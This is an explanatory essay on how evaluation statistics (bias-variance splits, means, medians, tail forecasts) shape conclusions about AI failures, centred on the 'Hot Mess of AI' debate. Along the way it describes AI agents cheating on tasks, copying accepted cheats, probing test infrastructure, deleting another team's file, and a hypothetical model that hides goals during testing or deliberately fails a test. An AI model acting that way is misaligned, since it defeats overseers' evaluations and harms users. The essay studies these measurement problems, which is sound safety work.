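The mean minimises total squared error, because the total stops falling where the distances to higher answers add up to the same amount as the distances to lower ones. The median minimises total absolute error, because raising an estimate slightly moves it towards every answer above it and away from every answer below it, so the total keeps falling until half the answers are on each side. All-or-nothing error counts only exact matches as correct, so the most common answer minimises it.

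If the true value is 5, the mean of the model's ten answers is 5 too high and their median is 5 too low, so "the model overestimates" and "the model underestimates" are both defensible descriptions. Someone who adds up many such estimates for a budget will get about twice the true total, while someone who asks the model once will probably get a number that is too low.

### One big miss or many small ones

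The choice of error measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that, over ten predictions, Model C misses by 3 every time, while Model D misses by 1 nine times and by 15 once. Model D has the lower mean absolute error (2.4 against 3), but Model C has the lower mean squared error (9 against 23.4).

| Measure | Model C | Model D | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 2.4 | D |
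| Mean squared error | 9 | 23.4 | C |
| All-or-nothing error | 1 | 1 | Tie |

D is the better choice if the harm from a miss grows in proportion to its size. Under squared error, the miss of 15 counts 225 times as much as a miss of 1, which might suit a drug dose but would be excessive for a delivery time. Neither model ever gives the exact answer, so they score the same on all-or-nothing error.

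### Splitting error into bias and variance

Squared error has one property that makes it popular for explaining how a model fails. Call the correct answer t, one of the model's answers Y, and the mean of its answers m. Then:

(t − Y)² = (t − m)² + 2(t − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)²

The differences m − Y average to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the answers. What remains is:

average squared error = (t − m)² + average of (m − Y)² = bias² + variance

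Bias is the distance from the correct answer to the model's mean answer, and variance is the spread of the answers around that mean. In the example with ten estimates and a true value of 5, the average squared error is 925, of which 25 is bias² and 900 is variance.

The split between bias and variance depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. If Model C always misses by 3 in the same direction, all of its error is bias. If half its answers are 3 too high and half are 3 too low, all of its error is variance, although its mean absolute and mean squared errors are the same in both cases.

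Absolute error doesn't divide up this way. The ten estimates have a median of 0 and are on average 10 away from it. If variation had a fixed cost, it would always add 10 to the distance between the median and the truth. But its effect depends on what the truth is:

| True value | Distance from the median | Average absolute error | Effect of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | +9 |
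| 100 | 100 | 90 | −10 |

In the last row, variation helps because the one stray answer is correct. Variation can also help under all-or-nothing error when the model's most common answer is wrong, because only a different answer could be right. When the most common answer is right, variation creates errors.

Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that only some error measures can be split cleanly into bias and variance. In a clean split, the variance term doesn't depend on the correct answer, and the bias term compares only the central answer with the central truth. Apart from changes of scale, the measures that allow this all belong to a family called Bregman divergences. David Pfau had already derived the general split for this family in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025), a manuscript dating from 2013. The family includes squared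 error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It excludes absolute and all-or-nothing error, so no definition of bias and variance can give them a clean split.

Squared error gives a tidy split, but Heskes points out that it and similar measures are sensitive to outliers. In the example above, the estimate of 100 accounts for 98% of the total squared error.

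### The "hot mess" paper

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used the split to study whether extremely capable AI systems, if they fail, will consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended or act erratically and serve no goal. The paper took bias to represent consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome and variance to represent erratic failure. The project came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and built on a 2023 blog post in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the project, had argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

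Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances on all questions) / (sum of the errors on all questions)

A score of 0 means all the error comes from the model's central answers being wrong, and a score of 1 means it all comes from variation around them.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes faults in real software and unit tests check the result. The models also answered questions about safety matters such as being shut down. Each model generally answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance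 includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness in sampling.

The main multiple-choice results use the KL split. The researchers also tried squared error (the Brier score) and all-or-nothing error, and got qualitatively similar results with all three. For all-or-nothing error, they reported bias and variance separately and didn't calculate the ratio, because they couldn't simply add up the two parts over a set of questions. The choice of error measure therefore played little part in the dispute that followed, in which critics objected mainly to dividing variance by total error and calling the result "incoherence".

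### What the ratio measures on a single question

Suppose a question has two options, with the right answer written as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and the model picks the right one with probability p. A wrong choice has a squared error of 2, so the average squared error is 2(1 − p). The model's mean answer is (p, 1 − p), so the bias² is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is the remaining 2p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives p.

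On a single two-option question, then, the "incoherence" of a model's errors under squared error is just its accuracy. The other two splits behave differently:

| Chance of a right answer, p | Squared-error ratio | KL ratio | All-or-nothing error = bias + effect of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.9 = 1 − 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.6 = 1 − 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.4 = 0 + 0.4 |
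| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.1 = 0 + 0.1 |

The all-or-nothing bias drops from 1 to 0 as p rises past one half, and variation changes from reducing the error to causing all of it. A model that improves from 49% to 51% would seem to switch from consistent failure to purely erratic failure.

The KL column replaces zero probabilities with about one in a trillion, as the paper does. If a model answers with a single letter, the KL ratio is then roughly the share of its answers that differ from its most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong. The ratio reaches 1 once the right answer is clearly the most common.

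The two-option calculation applies exactly to each unit test in SWE-bench, because Hägele and colleagues score a test as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. The error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate on that test.

With more than two options, the squared-error ratio also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. A model that gets a four-option question right 40% of the time has a ratio of 0.4 if it always makes the same mistake, and 0.6 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options. This makes the ratio closer to what people mean by inconsistency, but it still rises with accuracy if the spread of mistakes stays the same. A model that guesses at random among four options has a ratio of 0.5, while one that is right 90% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake has a ratio of 0.9. Under KL, the random guesser's ratio is about 0.93.

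The all-or-nothing formula in the paper also needs a correction when there are more than two options, because it multiplies the variance by either 1 or −1. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and two wrong ones 50% and 30%, the formula gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the true error is 0.8, which would require a multiplier of −0.4.

For the main GPQA results, the frontier models gave a probability for each option, so they could express uncertainty. A model that gives each of four options 25% every time has no variance, so its ratio is 0. Its answers are no more informative than the random guesser's, but its errors count as perfectly consistent. Using stated probabilities also makes the KL measure sensitive to outliers. If a model gives the right option 90% in 29 answers and 0% in the thirtieth, that one answer accounts for about 90% of the measured error.

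Pooling over questions removes the direct link with accuracy. In the two-option case, the pooled ratio is an average of the p_i that gives more weight to questions the model often gets wrong. Models A and B from the first section have the same mean, but their pooled ratios are 0.4 and 0, because B's results don't vary on any task. The ratio reflects a real difference between them that the mean doesn't show. The ratio can also fall as a model improves. If a model has a 50% chance on half its questions and always gets the other half wrong, its ratio is 0.17. If it then learns to answer the first half perfectly, its accuracy doubles but its ratio drops to 0, because only the consistent errors are left.

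### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

The main finding is that models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated the ratio for each group. The ratio rose with reasoning length in every setting they tested, though at different rates. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's ratio started lowest and rose most steeply. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

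In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter called this result trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can also be consistent, and on a single pass/fail test, more failures lower the squared-error ratio. The models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, so that effect alone would have produced the opposite trend. The result therefore does reflect how the models' errors were distributed.

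Difficulty could still explain why length and inconsistency are correlated. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the ratio was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

This comparison holds the question fixed but doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For many questions, a short argument might make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument could support any of the options. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever model answered. That explanation fits multiple-choice tests better than SWE-bench, which has no listed options. But an agent that takes more actions on SWE-bench also has more ways to end up with different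 code.

When the researchers deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, the ratio fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The companies haven't published how these budgets work, so we can't be sure that only length changed. The result still counts against the idea that longer reasoning makes a model's errors less consistent. Long reasoning may instead often be a sign that an attempt is going badly.

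The LessWrong post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the ratio lumps together agents that lose track of earlier instructions, agents that fail to look for information they need, and agents whose values are wrong for the situation. It predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency on long tasks, and suggests testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides. The post has no data, but this test would be more informative about causes than measuring the ratio again.

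Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent, as expected from the effect of voting. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the squared-error bias stayed the same. An agent can't use this kind of averaging to undo an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

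### Larger models

The results for model size are much less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had a lower ratio on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the ratio stayed level or rose with model size, and the researchers called the rise noisy. The ratio also tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 on the hardest questions, but not for Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted the ratio better than model size did.

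The link between accuracy and the ratio causes most trouble here. If a small model gets a hard two-option question right 10% of the time and a large model gets it right 40% of the time, the squared-error ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The KL ratio would rise too. Saying that the larger model's errors are more incoherent would then just mean that it finds the right answer more often. The ratio should rise on hard questions as models begin to solve them, although this doesn't prove that better accuracy caused the rise on MMLU.

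Two other results suggested more clearly that larger or more intelligent systems are less coherent. In one, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. However, these networks always chose their most likely output. The variation must therefore have come from the different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem, so it is a different quantity from the one measured on GPQA.

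The other was the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 blog post. Five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. But the coherence raters were asked how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single set of goals, which doesn't measure the share of its errors that comes from variance. A company with many projects could seem incoherent even if it never made a mistake.

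### The critics and the replies

In the best-known critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (LessWrong, February 2026), RobertM accepted that the paper could have reported an honest result about task length but objected to its claims about model size and future AI. One example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes almost no errors but has an error-incoherence of at least 99.9%. RobertM asked why anyone should find this reassuring about the model's goals. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

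Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but thought the model in the first example would be much safer than one whose errors were consistent. If it pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would tend to differ between copies and over time, so its bad behaviour would be less coordinated.

That is a fair argument for preferring variance to bias when total error is the same, but the ratio doesn't show the total. A model with an error of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.9 has 0.05 of consistent error, 50 times as much as a model with an error of 0.001 and a ratio of 0. Someone worried about consistent misbehaviour would do better to look at the bias itself, which the paper also plots.

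RobertM also argued that bias caused by a lack of ability is different from that caused by a lack of propensity. The small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they couldn't do the task, which is no evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself produce a propensity, and suggested that "intention" might be a better word than "propensity".

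The objection is strong whichever word one uses. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception, and the ratio can't distinguish this from deliberately choosing the wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the training objectives for their tasks were meaningfully misspecified. Their bias scores therefore come mostly from cases where the intended goal was clear and the model failed to meet it.

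They also disagreed about models that behave well in tests while hiding other goals. RobertM said that the paper assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would show up as bias. That is true if the test includes the situations in which the model misbehaves. If the model behaved well whenever it was tested, the only errors measured would be ordinary slips, and its ratio could be high.

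Even misbehaviour that occurs during the test may barely change the ratio. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 tests, which gives a squared-error ratio of 0.90. If it deliberately failed the same test every time, the ratio would be 0.89, so an evaluator who looked only at the ratio would have no reason to suspect the deliberate failure.

David Johnston's comments led RobertM to soften some of the post's claims about the results. Johnston also gave a better argument for the paper's relevance. He argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would know how to achieve it and would usually have no reason to act at random. Mostly random failures would therefore be some evidence against the theory that AI systems become competent in new situations before they learn the right goals. Another commenter objected that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as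 in games where a predictable player loses. Johnston described the paper as extremely weak evidence about whether future AI will be confused or scheming.

Sohl-Dickstein put more trust in extrapolation, noting that trends in small systems have often continued in large ones. But extrapolation requires a consistent trend. For model size, the clearest trends came from the survey and the toy networks, which are the least like the systems people worry about. Even the frontier models in the study were the ones available in summer 2025.

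### A new name for the measure

The term "incoherence" caused part of the dispute. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled or works against itself, which makes it sound less capable of carrying out a plan. A member of the paper's team replied on LessWrong that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the study hadn't measured how many errors models make or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

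The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* published by the ICLR conference uses the original wording: the longer models spend reasoning and taking actions, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues call the measure "error-incoherence" and write that the models' failures become more incoherent. This is a much narrower claim, because a model can make fewer errors overall while the remaining ones become less consistent.

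Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, and said they had edited it. Hägele and colleagues originally wrote that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". In the edited version, they say only that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent, and they describe the relationship between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. They also replaced a warning that incoherent AI can still be dangerous with a paragraph on the limits of their method, which needs tasks with well-defined correct outcomes.

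The revised abstract still predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. A rising share of variance doesn't establish that, because bias can rise at the same time. If a model's bias² went from 0.10 to 0.15 while its variance went from 0.10 to 0.30, its error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 67%, even though its consistent error had also grown.

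## Means, medians and rare extreme results

Suppose an evaluator tests two models in 25 scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. Model E misbehaves in 4% of runs in every scenario. Model F always misbehaves in one scenario and never in the other 24.

| Summary of the 25 rates | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4% | 4% |
| Median | 4% | 0 |
| Highest rate | 4% | 100% |
| Share of scenarios with a rate above 10% | 0 | 4% |
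| Share of scenarios with a rate above 1% | 100% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one bad run when each scenario gets one run | 64% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the means would conclude that both models have the same weak tendency to misbehave. They would infer from the medians that F has no such tendency, and from the highest rates that F is much more dangerous than the other model. Moving the cut-off from 10% to 1% changes which model looks worse. F's propensity depends on a condition that holds in only one scenario, and no single one of these numbers describes it well.

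Testing each scenario only a few times also distorts the median and the maximum. With five runs per scenario, E would misbehave about five times in 125 runs, usually in four or five different scenarios. The other 20 or so scenarios would show no misbehaviour, so E's measured median would be 0, the same as F's. One bad run in five is a rate of 20%, so E's highest measured rate would almost always be at least 20%, even though its true rate is 4% in every scenario.

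Real agents can resemble F. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents that can see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, the average cheating rate would be about 4% if one agent in 20 had a cheating neighbour and 23% if half of them did. In another experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An average over agents working alone would not reveal this behaviour.

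### Averaging scores across games

Researchers who train agents to play Atari games face the same choice of summary. Each game has its own points system, so they rescale the scores to make random play 0 and an average human player 1. An agent can still score 20 on one game and almost nothing on the rest. Here are three imaginary agents on eight games:

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
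|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.1 on seven games, 20 on one | 2.59 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H | 0 on three games, 0.9 on one, 1 on four | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| K | 0.8 on all eight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

G has the highest mean, H the highest median and K the highest interquartile mean. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it because a few unusual games can dominate the mean, while an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median.

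They also tested how much luck affected published rankings on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which agents learn each game from only two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had trained each agent three or five times. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller samples of those runs to see how the results varied.

The median needed about 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups can run. It was also biased with few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03 on average, more than a third of SPR's lead over one of its rivals. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

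Two published rankings changed. An algorithm called DER had scored below one called OTR, but with more runs DER looked better. DER had also scored below CURL, but CURL's developers had used a more generous scoring rule, similar to taking an agent's best score during training instead of its final score. Under that rule, DER scored far above CURL's published results.

The first reversal was probably due to luck, and a more stable summary would have reduced the effect of luck. The second came from taking a maximum within each training run, and averaging differently across games would not have corrected it. Neither reversal came from replacing a median with a mean.

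*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses the interquartile mean as the main score for agents playing modified Atari games. It first averages the scores from each game's modified versions, so that games with more versions don't count for more. The interquartile mean suits questions about typical skill, but it would be a bad choice for measuring rare harm. Model F's interquartile mean is 0 because the calculation drops the highest quarter of its rates, which includes the one scenario in which it always misbehaves.

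### Rankings that change when other models join

Leaderboards that combine several tests often avoid the problem of different scales by comparing models with each other. A model's mean win rate is the share of the other models it beats on a test, averaged over the tests. Suppose a leaderboard lists only Models P and Q, and then R and S join:

| Test | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80 | 76 | 50 | 52 |
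| Mathematics | 70 | 66 | 40 | 41 |
| Coding | 60 | 63 | 61 | 62 |
| Mean score | 70 | 68.3 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Mean win rate, P and Q only | 67% | 33% | | |
| Mean win rate, all four models | 67% | 78% | 11% | 44% |

P ranks above Q at first, but Q ranks above P once R and S are added, although neither P nor Q has changed. R and S are far weaker overall, but they score between P and Q on coding, so P, which trails Q by three points there, now has three losses on that test instead of one. Mean rank, which averages a model's position on each test, produces the same reversal. A company could unintentionally cause such a reversal by entering several versions of a similar model.

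When Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) extended ScandEval, a benchmark for Germanic languages, in *Encoder vs Decoder*, they wanted every task to count equally, large differences to count for more than small ones, and new models to have little effect on the scores of existing ones. They found that the mean score doesn't count tasks equally, because scores have a wider range on some tasks than on others, but it meets the other two requirements. The mean rank counts tasks equally but ignores the size of differences.

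Their compromise, the "mean rank score", gives the best model on each dataset a score of 1. The next model gets the same score unless it is significantly worse. If it is, the gap between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of all the models' scores on that dataset, is added to its score. The calculation continues down the list, and each model's final score is its average over the datasets.

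Adding a model can still change the scaled gap between the others, because it changes the standard deviation. If two models score 80 and 70, the standard deviation is 5 points and they are two standard deviations apart. If a third model scores 20, the standard deviation rises to about 26 points and the gap between the first two falls to 0.4 standard deviations. Nielsen and colleagues' method stops a tiny difference from counting as a full place, but one very weak model can make a test count for much less in the comparison between two strong ones.

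### Opposite effects that cancel out

Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. A hiring test might give a positive score when a model favours women and a negative score when it favours men. If the model scores +0.2 on nursing jobs and −0.2 on engineering jobs, its mean is 0, the same as for a model with no bias on any job. "No overall bias" would be an accurate summary, even though the model would discriminate against men applying for nursing jobs and women applying for engineering jobs.

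Averaging the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs, would give 0.2, which reveals the bias. However, this also makes random error look like bias. If a perfectly fair model's score on each job has a typical random error of 0.1, the average size would be about 0.08, so evaluators need to compare the result with what chance alone would produce.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop 22 models from cheating on hacking challenges. Under the strictest instructions, the average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Some of those four increases may be chance, because the study's 1,518 runs covered 23 tasks and three sets of instructions, or one run for each combination of model, task and instructions. A single extra cheating run would raise a model's rate by more than four percentage points. The models that still cheated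 also changed their methods, searching the web less and probing the test's infrastructure more.

In such cases, the share of models that got worse is useful alongside the average change. A dispute in economics led to a similar suggestion. Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries and "mirrors", which pay a lottery's average value for certain but are described in an equally complicated way. On average, people misvalued both in similar ways, and Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity. Critics replied that the median participant valued mirrors correctly and misvalued only the lotteries, as the standard theory of risk attitudes would predict.

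Oprea objected that the medians were unstable and unrepresentative. Simonsohn, one of the critics, answered in *“Complexity” 2* (2025) that most of the medians for individual mirrors stayed exactly the same when the researchers resampled the data, and that for one mirror, only about 3% of people gave a value close to the mean. Simonsohn argues that the mean is right for predicting what a seller would earn from 100 lotteries and the median is better for describing people, but came to think that the share of people who behave as a theory predicts is more informative than either.

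### One cheating rate for 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, the same number as in the example of Models E and F. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

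With every scenario counting equally, each average limits what the separate rates can be:

| Model | Mean cheating rate | Highest possible rate in one scenario | Fewest scenarios with any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | about 20% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 100% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 100% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 100% | 16 |

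The two Claude models have almost the same mean as E and F. Either Claude model could cheat occasionally in every scenario, or nearly always in one and hardly ever elsewhere. Astra could not be like F, because cheating every time in even one scenario would give it a mean of at least 4%. Astra could still have a higher worst-case rate than Fable if Astra cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and Fable cheated about 4% of the time in every scenario.

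The large gap between the Claude models and both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 doesn't depend on choosing the mean. Gemini and Grok have means more than ten times the Claude models', and each must have cheated in more than half the scenarios, so their medians cannot be 0. Smaller differences are much less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which readers can use to check whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them.

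Faisal's article describes Astra as cheating in 0.8% "of scenarios". That is impossible with 25 scenarios, because the smallest share above zero is 4%. The 0.8% is an average over runs. Such an average can differ greatly from the share of scenarios affected, as it did in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests.

The models' ranking also depends on the kind of harm. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, but they cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. Anyone who combined the tracker's 17 benchmarks into one safety ranking would have to decide how much cheating matters compared with being easy to attack.

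### What zero failures can show

If a model never fails a test, the mean, median and maximum of its observed failures are all 0, but its true failure rate may still be above zero. Kaur calculates how much a result with no failures should change someone's mind.

As with repeated failures in pass@k, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the harm rate. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the harm rate is p and one in which it is half that. The evidence from a clean test is the ratio of the two chances. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test AdvBench, the results are:

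| Harm rate p | Chance of no harm in 520 prompts | Shift in the odds towards half that rate | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 times | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |

A clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average. At 0.01%, a clean result is almost as likely from the more dangerous model as from the safer one. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the result would put the chance of the safer one at just under 51% after seeing it.

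Finding only one harmful answer can be evidence of safety if the rate at issue is high enough. In 520 prompts, a 1% rate would produce 5.2 harmful answers on average and a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6, so finding only one favours the lower rate. When the rate at issue is 0.1%, a harmful answer is unlikely under either hypothesis, so finding one is stronger evidence of danger than finding none is of safety.

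A developer can always report an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. If a test of 520 prompts produces none, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. A model that answers a million similar prompts could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. They rarely are, because test designers often write many versions of the same request. If the prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

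The unit of counting can also be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which would be more relevant to users. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be from 0.24% (4 responses) to 1.2% (20 responses).

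For very rare harms, larger tests of the same kind eventually become impractical. If a test is limited to 100,000 independent prompts, finding no harm shifts the odds less than twofold for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers would need a different kind of evidence for a catastrophic risk this rare, but doesn't claim that any particular risk is.

More prompts also don't reveal how a model behaves in a situation that the test leaves out. If the test omitted Model F's one bad scenario, F would pass every run, however many the evaluator made. An evaluator can't use a result with no failures to put a limit on harm in real use without some reason to think that real use resembles the test.

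### Forecasting from the upper tail

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how likely the model was to respond differently. Two prompts may both produce refusals even though the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with the first and a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying with the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these chances and use the highest of them to predict failures that have not yet happened.

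They call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability, and they summarize a set of queries in three ways:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once.

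Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If a model answers 100,000 queries and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harm, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query exceeds a 1% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The aggregate risk would also be 63% if one query had a 63% chance of producing harm and the others had none.

When every probability is small, the aggregate risk for n queries is close to 1 − e^(−n × mean), so the true mean would be enough to calculate it. But the mean is hard to measure when a few rare queries account for most of it. If one query in 10,000 always produces harm and the others never do, the true mean is 0.01%, but a test of 1,000 queries will miss every harmful query about 90% of the time and give a mean of 0.

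The forecasting method first converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a roughly straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. This is equivalent to assuming that the negative logarithm of the highest probability expected falls as a power law in the number of queries.

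For example, suppose the riskiest query in a typical batch of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in a typical batch of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance:

| Number of queries | −log10 of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

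The second column falls by a third each time the number of queries rises tenfold. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harm, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces harm about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. Using two Claude models and their base models, they predicted the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

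They compared this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast depends mostly on typical queries. That method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Relying on typical queries to forecast the most dangerous ones therefore tended to make the model look safer than it was.

Extreme results also affect the average forecasting error, which was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer relying on a single forecast should be prepared for an error of that size.

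The method also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of useful instructions but can differ from it. Within these limits, the results support using the upper tail as an early warning. They don't show that the method can predict what a determined attacker will do, because the simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers.

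### Expected harm and irreversible harm

The strongest reason for using a mean is that harms often add up. Suppose a company runs a million tasks spread evenly over the 25 scenarios, and each act of misbehaviour costs $10 to fix. Models E and F would each cost the company about $400,000. An estimate based on F's median rate would be $0, and one based on its highest rate would be $10 million.

For this purpose, the mean has to reflect how often each scenario comes up and how much damage each failure does. A plain cheating rate leaves out the damage. In Gray Swan's test, one agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That run counts the same as one in which an agent cheated without harming anyone.

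*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving and rates 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The median report is minor, but the mean depends on how much worse a severe incident is than a minor one. If the four levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, severe incidents make up 12% of the total harm. If they count as 0, 1, 10 and 100, severe incidents make up 62%. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cause severe harm in ordinary use.

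The reason to look at rare extreme results is that some harms cannot be undone. After a reversible failure, a developer can compensate the victim, fix the model and continue. A system with a 0.1% chance each day of causing an irreversible disaster has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one, and its good record before the disaster does not make up for the harm.

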